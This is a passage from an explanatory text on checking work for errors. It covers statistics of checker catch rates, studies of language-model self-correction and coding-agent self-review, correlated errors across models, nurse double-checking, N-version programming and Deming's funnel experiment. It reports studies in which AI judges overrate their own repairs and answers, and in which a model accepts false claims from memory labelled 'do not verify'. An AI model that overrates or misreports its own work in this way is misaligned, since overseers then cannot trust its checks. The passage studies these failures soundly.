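The repeated trial measures repeatability, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. If the checker in the example gave the same verdicts on a second pass through the 1,000 items, its repeatability would be perfect, but it would still miss the same 20 defects. Poor repeatability, however, rules out high accuracy, because when a checker gives two different verdicts on the same item, one of them must be wrong.

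Agreement between several checkers has the same limit, because they can share the same mistakes. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, had three language models label recordings of agents at work. In 85% of the recordings, all three gave the same label for whether and how the agent had checked its solution. When the researchers compared each model's labels with human-reviewed labels for 20 recordings, the models were 77% to 87% accurate.

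A perfect score on a small sample only puts a lower bound on a checker's catch rate. Suppose a checker catches 30 of 30 seeded defects. If its true catch rate were 90%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The lowest catch rate that would give a perfect score at least 5% of the time is 0.05^(1/30), or about 90.5%. The result therefore supports a catch rate of at least about 90% with 95% confidence, but not a claim that the checker catches every defect.

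Supporting a claim of a higher catch rate takes many more defects. The checker has to catch 59 out of 59 to support a rate of 95%, and 299 out of 299 to support 99%. If it misses one defect out of 30, the lower limit drops to about 85%, and it would have to catch 45 out of 46 to bring the limit back to 90%.

The same calculation works for false alarms. If the checker flags none of 30 good items, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. The calculation also applies to each type of defect separately, so 30 defects spread over six types are too few to estimate the catch rate for any one type well. Running a model 30 times on one defect doesn't help, because it measures only how consistently the model handles that defect.

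Matching the real defect rate makes the test longer. If 1% of real items are defective, a test with 30 seeded defects at that rate needs 3,000 items. A tester may reasonably use a higher rate to save time, but should then treat the result as provisional until there is evidence from real work.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

A worker who sees a spring left in the dish knows that something is wrong, where the problem is and how to fix it. When a language model checks a long argument or a program, these can be three separate abilities. Detection is recognising that the work contains an error, location is finding the step that went wrong, and repair is producing a correct version.

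Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, made an early attempt to test finding errors separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step puzzle solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 model and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" while sorting four words alphabetically. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake, or reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

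When Tyen and colleagues asked the models about each step separately instead of the whole solution, the models became more likely to report a mistake in a solution that had none, because each extra question gave them another chance to raise a false alarm.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a solution once the first mistake was located, Tyen and colleagues cut each solution back to that mistake and had the model continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made up to 11% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%. They concluded that the main obstacle was finding mistakes. But PaLM 2 never had to explain or fix the faulty step, so the test shows that it could often succeed when it tried again from the right place.

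Models have since become much better at finding mistakes in these puzzles. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that, on the same solutions, OpenAI's o3 located 64% to 92% of errors, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4.

Mistakes are harder to find in long agent runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models recordings of agent runs that were dozens of steps long. The best model identified the first mistake in 27% of the failed software runs and 32% of the failed runs in which agents operated a computer. The models were better at deciding whether a run had failed, but each one either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones. A small model trained for the task located mistakes better than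 all six, so size was not the main limitation.

### Li's accuracy-correction paradox

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested the three abilities on 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model first solved the problems. Li then ran separate trials on the solutions it got wrong, in which the model said whether its solution was correct, tried to correct it without help, or tried again with a hint about where the error was.

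| Model | Problems solved at first | Errors detected | Errors repaired without a hint | Errors repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) | 19 of 148 (13%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |

The strongest model corrected the smallest share of its own errors without a hint, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but "deeper" errors. A weak model may make an addition error that it corrects on a second pass, while a strong model's error is more likely to come from misinterpreting the problem, which rereading the solution may not reveal.

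The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors as arithmetic, logic or misunderstanding, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only eight or nine errors per model. A fairer test would compare the models on the same problems, since the few that DeepSeek got wrong may have been the hardest in the set.

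The results show that a model's rates of detecting and correcting errors can differ. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its errors but corrected 29% when asked to check its work, presumably because it sometimes reached the right answer by solving the problem again. Hints helped DeepSeek in this sample, although Li concludes that they hurt every model. The hints came from the models themselves, so a bad hint may have pointed to the wrong step.

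More importantly, Li measured detection only on wrong answers and did not count how often the models flagged correct ones. GPT-3.5's 82% may therefore reflect a tendency to flag answers more than an ability to tell right from wrong.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tests the model on right answers as well as wrong ones. On one set of questions about how two sentences relate, the model judged its own answers with a *d′* of 0.53, far below the 2.5 of the checker in the example. Together with the reported strictness, this implies that it flagged about 66% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose from 59.4% to 66.1%, partly because it kept about 60% of the right answers it had flagged, so those false alarms did not lower its accuracy.

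### How well current agents check their own work

Luo and colleagues provide the fullest recent measurement. They studied ten models working as command-line agents on a benchmark of 89 tasks. For each run, they found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, recreated its files from that point and ran the official tests on them. This let them compare the true result with the conclusion of the agent's own check.

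The agents could run programs and read the output, so these checks were not intrinsic self-correction. In one run, an agent wrote a proof that *n* + *m* equals *m* + *n*, and the proof checker rejected it. The agent read the error message and corrected one step, and the proof then passed.

Agents checked their first complete solution in more than 99% of runs, though nothing in their basic instructions told them to. The results of those checks were much less consistent:

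| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions caught | Right solutions passed | Passed solutions that were right | Caught errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 93% | 30% | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 93% | 63% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 90% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 92% | 64% | 75% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 90% | 52% | 49% |

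On average the agents passed 90% of their right solutions. The other 10% includes a few checks that gave no usable result, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 10%. These rates are not terrible, but because about two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong, only about half of the solutions that passed were right. In the running example, where the checker is somewhat better and defects are far rarer, 97.7% of passed items are good. A pass therefore means little unless we also know how much of the work was right before the check.

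The results for repair are the opposite of Li's. GPT-5.5 repaired 75% of the errors it caught, and the small Qwen model only 24%. The small model caught a larger share of its errors, but GPT-5.5 caught and repaired a larger share of its wrong first solutions overall, about 37% compared with 17%. Li's models could use only their own reasoning, while these agents could test each repair, which may explain much of the difference. The stronger agents' lower catch rates fit Li's idea that strong models are left with errors that are harder to see, although Luo and colleagues did not test that idea.

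Rahman and colleagues also found that results depended on the environment. In software tasks, the agents' reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of the tasks because tests exposed the error and then confirmed the repair. Agents operating a computer usually noticed something had gone wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

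Identifying an error is not always enough to correct it. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models their wrong answers alongside the right ones and asked them to write hints for themselves that did not reveal the answer. When the models tried again with those hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average.

Larger models have much less trouble with repair. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real software changes that had each introduced a defect, which developers typically took about three months to fix. Five current models fixed the defect 91% of the time when it was described to them. When given only the original task, they completed it and avoided the defect in just 20% of cases. One defect came from reading a list of values twice when Python allowed it to be read only once. The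 fix was a single line, but all eleven models in the wider study missed the defect.

Patel and colleagues then had three of the agents review their finished code and repair any problems they found. This raised the share of tasks completed without the later defect, but it also broke code that had been working:

| Model | Original task completed | After self-review | Completed without the later defect | After self-review |
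|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 70% | 18% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 68% | 25% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 57% | 17% | 18% |

All three reviews look successful if we count only the defects avoided. For GPT-5.6 Sol, asking the agent before it started work to consider cases that the task description left out worked better than the reviews. This raised the share of tasks completed without the later defect to 32%, while the share of original tasks completed fell by only two percentage points.

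## Making the second look independent of the first

When one check misses too many errors, people often add another. Many hospitals, for example, require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) examined this practice at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer then compared the observers' records with the children's charts, without knowing which doses had been double-checked.

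Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. It told the two nurses to work separately and not to share details of the medicine, and it included a flow chart of their roles. In practice, almost none of them worked that way:

- 36 doses (1.0%) received an independent check.
- 3,296 doses (92.5%) received a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other at least one of the details to check.
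- 231 doses (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none.

The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except a mistimed dose. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, Westbrook and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21. The data are therefore consistent with double-checking lowering the odds of an error by as much as 35% or raising them by as much as 21%. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, at an estimated cost to the hospital of A$2.7 million a year.

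Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416 of them. Errors were less likely in the double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so a primed check may still help when a nurse asks for it because something seems uncertain. But the nurses who chose to check were also less likely to be multitasking. The analysis adjusted for this and other recorded differences, but could not adjust for how careful each nurse was.

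The study does not establish whether independent checks prevent errors. Only 43 of the 5,140 doses received one, so Westbrook and colleagues had to group these with the doses that received primed checks. The study was also observational, so nobody assigned the checks at random.

Westbrook and colleagues cite one randomised simulation, by Douglass and colleagues, in which 43 pairs of nurses worked through a scenario with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check found the errors (33%), compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to check singly (9%). With so few pairs, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time even if double-checking made no difference. Most double-checking pairs still missed the errors, and in some pairs the second nurse falsely reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

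A hospital could report excellent adherence to double-checking while almost none of its checks were independent, as in Sydney. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow double-checking policies. Reported adherence ranged from about half of doses to nearly all, but researchers often counted a check as done if somebody had documented it, whether or not it was independent. Nurses skipped checks mostly for practical reasons, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse nearby.

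### Sharing responsibility between checkers

Adding a second checker can also change how the first one works. Deming argued that two inspectors can be less reliable than one, because each relies on the other to do the job and neither is fully responsible for the result. A related tendency is social loafing, in which people make less effort when others share the task.

Nurses recognise this risk, but more readily in their colleagues than in themselves. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals for *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. Of these, 86% agreed that a second person's check can catch an individual's errors, and 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. But 45% agreed that the two people sometimes make the same mistake. Some 30% thought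 that some colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15% agreed that they sometimes did so themselves.

The survey measured beliefs, so it cannot show how much less careful people are when they share a check. Social loafing in language models is only an analogy here, because a model has no information that a second check will follow unless its prompt indicates it.

### The mathematics of shared misses

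Suppose a piece of work contains 100 defects and two checkers each catch 80 of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker catches 16 of the 20 defects that the first one missed, and four escape. If the second checker instead catches only four of those 20, then 16 escape, even though each checker still catches 80 of the original 100.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers both cases. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, then:

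share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the share of defects that two independent checkers would both miss, and the second is what the correlation adds. When both miss rates are 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. Out of 100 defects, four escape at a correlation of zero, 16 at 0.75, and 20 at 1, where the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

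The formula also shows how much less careful inspectors must become for Deming's claim to hold. Suppose one inspector working alone misses 20% of the defects, and each becomes less careful when a second is added. If their misses are independent, each inspector's miss rate has to rise to about 45% before the pair does worse than the single inspector. With a correlation of 0.75, it only has to rise to about 25%. Loss of care and shared misses are therefore much more damaging together than either is alone.

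Misses can be correlated even if the two checkers never communicate, because some defects are harder to see than others. Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software reliability, put this into a formula in 1985. Let *θ* be the probability that a checker misses a particular defect. Two checkers working separately will both miss it with probability *θ*². Averaging over all the defects gives:

share missed by both = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

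The variance is zero only if every defect is equally hard to find. Suppose 80 of the 100 defects are easy, with a 5% chance of being missed, and 20 are hard, with an 80% chance. Each checker still misses 20 on average (four easy and 16 hard). The mean of *θ* is 0.2 and its variance is 0.09, so both checkers miss 0.04 + 0.09 = 13% of the defects, compared with 4% if all were equally hard. A third checker of the same kind would still leave about ten defects, compared with fewer than one if all were equally hard.

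Hiding the first checker's result from the second prevents priming, but it does not make hard defects easier to find. To catch those, the second checker has to be good at finding defects that are difficult for the first.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of each one. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voting program compares the outputs and accepts the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. With three versions, a fault in one does no harm as long as the other two give the right answer.

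The idea resembles the use of spare parts in hardware, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why the comparison is uncertain. Hardware components can wear out independently, whereas software fails because of design faults, and separate teams may introduce the same ones.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately developed programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version then ran on a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence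 for the problem they had studied.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work, and pointed out that they had tested only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Extra versions can still be useful when failures are correlated, but nobody can calculate the whole system's reliability by multiplying the failure rates of its parts.

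In a later analysis of the faults, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to make the versions fail more independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish that separately written versions fail independently.

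Expense used to limit the method, because five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code notes that language models have greatly reduced this cost and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Versions from one model probably have more in common than those written by 27 programmers, so the independence assumption needs at least as much testing as before.

### Why shared misses stay hidden

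The mathematician George Pólya devised a way to estimate how many errors a text contains from the work of two proofreaders. Suppose the first finds *A* errors, the second finds *B*, and *C* of these are the same errors. If the text contains *N* errors in total, the first reader's catch rate is *A*/*N*. If the readers are independent, the first should also have caught that share of the second reader's *B* errors, so *C* = *B* × *A*/*N*. Rearranging gives:

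*N* = *AB*/*C*

In the running example, each reader finds 80 of 100 errors. The table compares independent readers with readers who share most of their misses.

| | Independent | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by both (*C*) | 64 | 76 |
| Different errors found | 96 | 84 |
| Estimated total (*AB*/*C*) | 100 | 84 |
| Errors actually remaining | 4 | 16 |

For the independent readers, the estimate is exactly right. For the others, it equals the number of errors already found, so the text appears clean when 16 errors remain. These two readers agreed more often because they had the same blind spots, so their agreement was not a good sign. The estimate is also too low when the readers are independent but some errors are harder to find than others. For the earlier example of 80 easy and 20 hard defects, it is about 88 instead of 100.

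The three counts *A*, *B* and *C* cannot reveal the failure, but seeded defects can if they include the kind of errors that both checkers miss. Gorbett and colleagues propose another method, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they share an error.

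This finds only some of the shared errors. Across three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false, but the method could confirm only 2% to 11% as false. It misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

### When a model reads its own words

A language model can fail to correct an error in its own reply that it would correct in someone else's message. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui tested this by putting the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. The test used about 2,000 errors, ranging from claims such as 1 + 1 = 3 to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

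Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the error appears as its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Each model could often correct the same error when a user made it, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training data that rarely shows someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

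The headline figure is a poor guide to how a present-day agent will behave. The 14 models did not include reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or even reversed. Tsui had also planted the errors. When models saw mistakes they had really made, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a lower bound on how many they had the knowledge to catch, but it suggests that models still miss most of their own errors when the apparent author is changed.

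Chen and colleagues, whose role-relabelling study appeared earlier, looked more closely at the effect of the label. They used 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each, and kept only tasks where the model had already failed to correct a planted error. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, either leaving the wrong claim only in the model's own thoughts or also repeating it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory.

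In 10 of the 12 combinations, the best of these labels significantly increased how often the model said the claim was wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The largest rise was for Llama-3.3-70B on logic puzzles, from 0% to 93%. Repeating the claim under the model's own label raised the rate by only about 7 points in the one setting where Chen and colleagues tried it, so repetition alone does not explain the effect. Warning the models that their earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help much either.

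Final answers hardly changed. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so relabelling mainly made them report errors they could already work around. This is still useful when work goes forward only if no error is reported. However, a label can also make a model more likely to accept an error. One model adopted a wrong claim from memory 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% after an instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it. An agent that stores "already checked, do not verify" next to a result could lead later steps to accept an error in the same way.

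The difference is smaller in real review tasks. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models repair faults in real software and then rate their own repairs, either in the same conversation or in a new one. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. It was 0.99 when the model rated the repair in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote the repair and the rating in a single reply. Most of the drop came from models overrating bad repairs.

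Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not produce this bias, and a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce it. The bias was weak or absent when the model rated someone else's work placed in its own turn. Testing a self-check on code the model didn't write can therefore make the check look better than it is.

### Preference for a model's own answers

When a model chooses between answers, it may also favour its own, but this is hard to prove because its own answer may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by keeping the answer fixed and comparing how different judges rank it. Every model in this study of medical questions ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding this information would not have helped.

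Other experiments find less evidence of favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may accept its own wrong answer only because the question is hard, so a fair test must check whether it would also accept an equally poor answer from another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the apparent preference disappeared after the analysis accounted for the quality of the work and for two judges that rated almost everything highly. The ten judges as a group showed no significant self-preference, although individual judges differed a good deal.

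These results may reflect both a model's favouritism towards its own answers and its agreement with what they say. If a model wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may write this in its answer and later rank that answer highly because it agrees with it, even if it doesn't recognise the answer as its own. Either way, the error gets through a self-check. Hiding who wrote the answer could reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't correct the false belief.

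### Errors that different models share

A different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models:

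effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With a correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent models. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same accuracy.

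Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people is not always wrong. But the number of effective votes stayed between about 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sets of sentences and on a test of choosing the better of two answers. It also changed little with the wording of the prompt, which fits Brilliant and colleagues' conclusion about minor differences between programmers' environments.

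Questions with more definite answers show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

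*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in a collection of results from 349 models and 60% of the time in another from 71 models, at least about double what chance would produce. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

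People's errors are correlated too, though perhaps less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. A set of questions with more surprising events will produce higher correlations, because a surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

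### Comparing the remedies

Of the four main remedies, the evidence is strongest for using a tool that gives its own result. A different model can help, but its accuracy matters at least as much as who made it. Starting a new conversation takes little effort and is probably worth doing, though the benefit is modest. The evidence for hiding the first model's reasoning is mostly indirect.

**Fresh context.** Khullar and colleagues provide the best evidence for a new conversation, because their models were reviewing their own work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the idea with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song's experiment added five errors to each. The same model then reviewed them with different amounts of information:

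| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The work and the original prompt, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a score that combines the two columns, the new session did significantly better than only the repeated review in the last row. Its small lead over a single review in the original conversation could be chance. Song withdrew an earlier version's claim of a clear advantage after finding that one run's records could not be verified and that the new session had come first in only one of the three runs. The last column may also be too harsh, since a reviewer might report a real problem that nobody had planted.

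Song's third row suggests that knowing the original prompt may not help a reviewer, although its difference from the first row was not quite significant. However, a reviewer who never sees the request cannot notice, for example, that the user wanted a dropdown and got a text box. Showing the reviewer the requirements but not the first model's explanation makes more sense, though Song did not test that combination.

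Extra information can prime a model to accept faulty reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models reviewed solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. They often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked the faulty step or invented a justification for it. They did not do this when the final answer was wrong. Solving the problem separately is therefore a good way to check an answer, but it can make a model less critical of the reasoning behind it.

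Telling the checker what to look for can also backfire. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared several prompts for finding errors in explanations. With a prompt aimed at omissions, the model found 11 percentage points more of them, but its false alarms on sound explanations rose from 20% to 50%, and it became worse at finding contradictions and invented facts. A loop could use a targeted prompt for a known weakness, as long as it also runs a separate, general check for other errors.

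**Another model.** *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine tests of logic, mathematics and knowledge. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, 90% of all items and 97.7% of those that passed were good, a gain of 7.7 percentage points.

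Gains were largest when a model checked answers from a different model family (a group of models with a common origin), smaller when the answers came from another model in its own family, and smallest when they were its own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Part of the difference in gain may arise simply because a strong model checking itself has few errors to remove, while the other models in the comparison included weaker ones with many. The higher acceptance of wrong answers is better evidence that similarity itself does harm.

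Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from mixing families. They had 15 models judge the same fixed claims and used simple trained classifiers to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the families differed.

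The two studies are compatible, because Gorbett and colleagues never compared a second model with a model checking itself. Moving the check to any other capable model may bring much of the benefit, and the choice of family may add less, because the second checker's miss rate can matter more than its correlation with the first. By the formula for shared misses, if two checkers each miss 20% of defects, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint misses from 9.8 to 8.2 per 100 defects. Halving the second checker's miss rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces them to 6.3. The best choice is the pair that misses the fewest seeded defects together, regardless of which companies made the models.

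A tool such as a compiler or a proof checker applies fixed rules, so it does not share a model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues observe that successful self-correction by models usually relies on a tool, on running the program or on special training. In the software tasks described earlier, tests likewise exposed errors that the agents' reasoning had missed.

A tool's independence depends on who decides what it checks. Tests that an agent writes may repeat its misreading of the request. Tests that already existed in the project, or that somebody else wrote from the original request, are less likely to. They can still reflect the same misunderstanding if the request was ambiguous, just as a single specification could have misled all of Knight and Leveson's programmers.

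## Deciding when to correct and when to leave the work alone

When a check finds a possible error, someone has to decide whether to change anything. Patel and colleagues asked coding agents to review their own finished work, and the agents removed some defects but also broke working code. Deming used the word "tampering" for a similar mistake in factories, adjusting a stable process in response to its routine variation. In *The Funnel Experiment*, Reshef summarises Deming's warning that adjusting such a process to make up for one bad result, or even one unusually good one, makes later results worse than leaving it alone.

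### Deming's funnel experiment

Deming used a marble, a funnel on a stand and a target marked on paper to demonstrate tampering. In *Tampering Dynamics*, Georgantzas and Orsini note that he credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, a statistician at the Nashua Corporation. Someone drops the marble through the funnel, marks where it comes to rest, and decides whether to move the funnel before the next drop. The marble rolls a little in a random direction, so it rarely stops directly below the funnel.

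The results are easiest to derive along a single line. Let the target be at 0 and the funnel at *f*, and let *e* be the distance the marble rolls, so that it stops at *x* = *f* + *e*. The rolls are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of *s*². Deming compared four rules:

1. **Leave the funnel over the target.** Each result is just the roll *e*, so the variance is *s*².
2. **Move the funnel from its present position to cancel the last miss.** The miss was *f* + *e*, so the new position is *f* − (*f* + *e*) = −*e*. The next result is the new roll minus the old one. The variances of two independent rolls add, which gives 2*s*².
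3. **Place the funnel as far from the target as the last result, but on the other side.** The new position is −*x*, so the next result is the new roll minus *x*. The whole of the last miss comes back with its sign reversed, and a new roll is added to it. By drop *n* the variance is *ns*².
4. **Place the funnel over the last result.** The next result is *x* plus a new roll. This is a random walk, and its variance is also *ns*².

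Rule 3 produces widening swings because it doesn't account for the funnel having already moved. Suppose the marble lands 3 inches to the right of the target, so the funnel goes 3 inches to the left of it. Even if the marble then landed directly below the funnel every time, it would land 3 inches left, then 3 inches right, and so on. Each real roll adds to the swing or reduces it, and on average the swings grow.

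Reshef reproduces a table in which Deming applied all four rules to the same 15 rolls. The last column below gives the average squared distance from the target, calculated from those results.

| Rule | Next funnel position | Variance at drop *n* | Average squared miss in 15 drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over the target | *s*² | 7.6 |
| 2 | Shifted to cancel the last miss | 2*s*² (from the second drop) | 20.7 |
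| 3 | Opposite the last result | *ns*² | 84.7 |
| 4 | Over the last result | *ns*² | 17.8 |

Fifteen drops are too few to match the theory closely. Rule 3 is a random walk that changes sides at every drop, so it has the same variance as rule 4, and the large gap between them here is chance. The swings under rule 3 don't widen in every run. In Deming's table, they reached 16 at the seventh drop and had shrunk to zero by the fifteenth.

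Georgantzas and Orsini give everyday examples of each kind of tampering. Someone follows rule 2 when they enter a conference room from a hallway, feel hot, and turn down the thermostat based on that one impression. Price wars follow rule 3. A firm follows rule 4 when it redraws a building's plans from the previous set after every alteration, so small mistakes accumulate until the plans no longer match the building. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, adds the example of a worker who matches each item's colour to the previous item instead of the original sample.

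*Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018) describes a class experiment in which student volunteers first fired a toy catapult without adjusting it. The control limits calculated from their shots were 11.1 inches apart. They then tried to hit a target at 80 inches, adjusting the catapult as they wished, and the limits widened to 28.1 inches. The unadjusted shots had averaged about 82 inches, so a single two-inch correction would have been enough to center them on the target. In a third stage, the students left the settings alone but held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time, which narrowed the limits to 8.9 inches. This was a small demonstration in which the students chose their own adjustments, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other processes.

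### MacGregor's reply and processes that drift

The chemical engineer John MacGregor objected to the general lesson people drew from the funnel experiment in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (1990). He accepted that active control sometimes increases variation, but argued that this was uncommon in industries that run continuous processes, where active control had given excellent results for decades.

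Deming's argument assumes a stable process with independent errors, so that the last miss contains no information about the next one. MacGregor's assumes that the process average wanders, which makes consecutive results similar, so the last miss helps predict the next. It also assumes that the effect of an adjustment is known.

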